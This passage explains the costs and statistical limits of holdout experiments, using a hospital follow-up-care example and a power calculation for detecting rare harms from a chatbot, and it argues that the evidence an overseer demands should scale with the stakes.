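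Holdouts can also harm the people in them. Suppose a hospital keeps 1,000 patients in a holdout, and 100 of them have a 40% risk of returning within a month. If follow-up care would have halved that risk, the holdout causes 20 extra returns to hospital. Learning that the care works may justify this in the first year, but a second year would cause another 20 returns just to check that it still does. The hospital could instead randomise only patients close to the cut-off for follow-up care, where staff are least sure who needs it. This would probably cause fewer extra returns, but it wouldn't measure the benefit for the patients at highest risk.

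For rare harms, even a large holdout may be too small. Suppose a chatbot doubles the rate of some serious harm from 1 in 10,000 users to 2 in 10,000. Researchers would need about 235,000 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting this increase at the usual significance level. Only a large service could run such a study, and if the chatbot was causing harm, the people in the holdout would be safer than everyone else.

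An overseer should demand more evidence when more is at stake. Fybish and Susnjak propose rating each system by the strength of its influence and the severity of its effects, then choosing how far to intervene. A music service could reasonably rely on logs and occasional experiments. When a hospital uses predictions to decide who gets a treatment, a holdout is easier to justify, especially while doctors don't know which group will do better.
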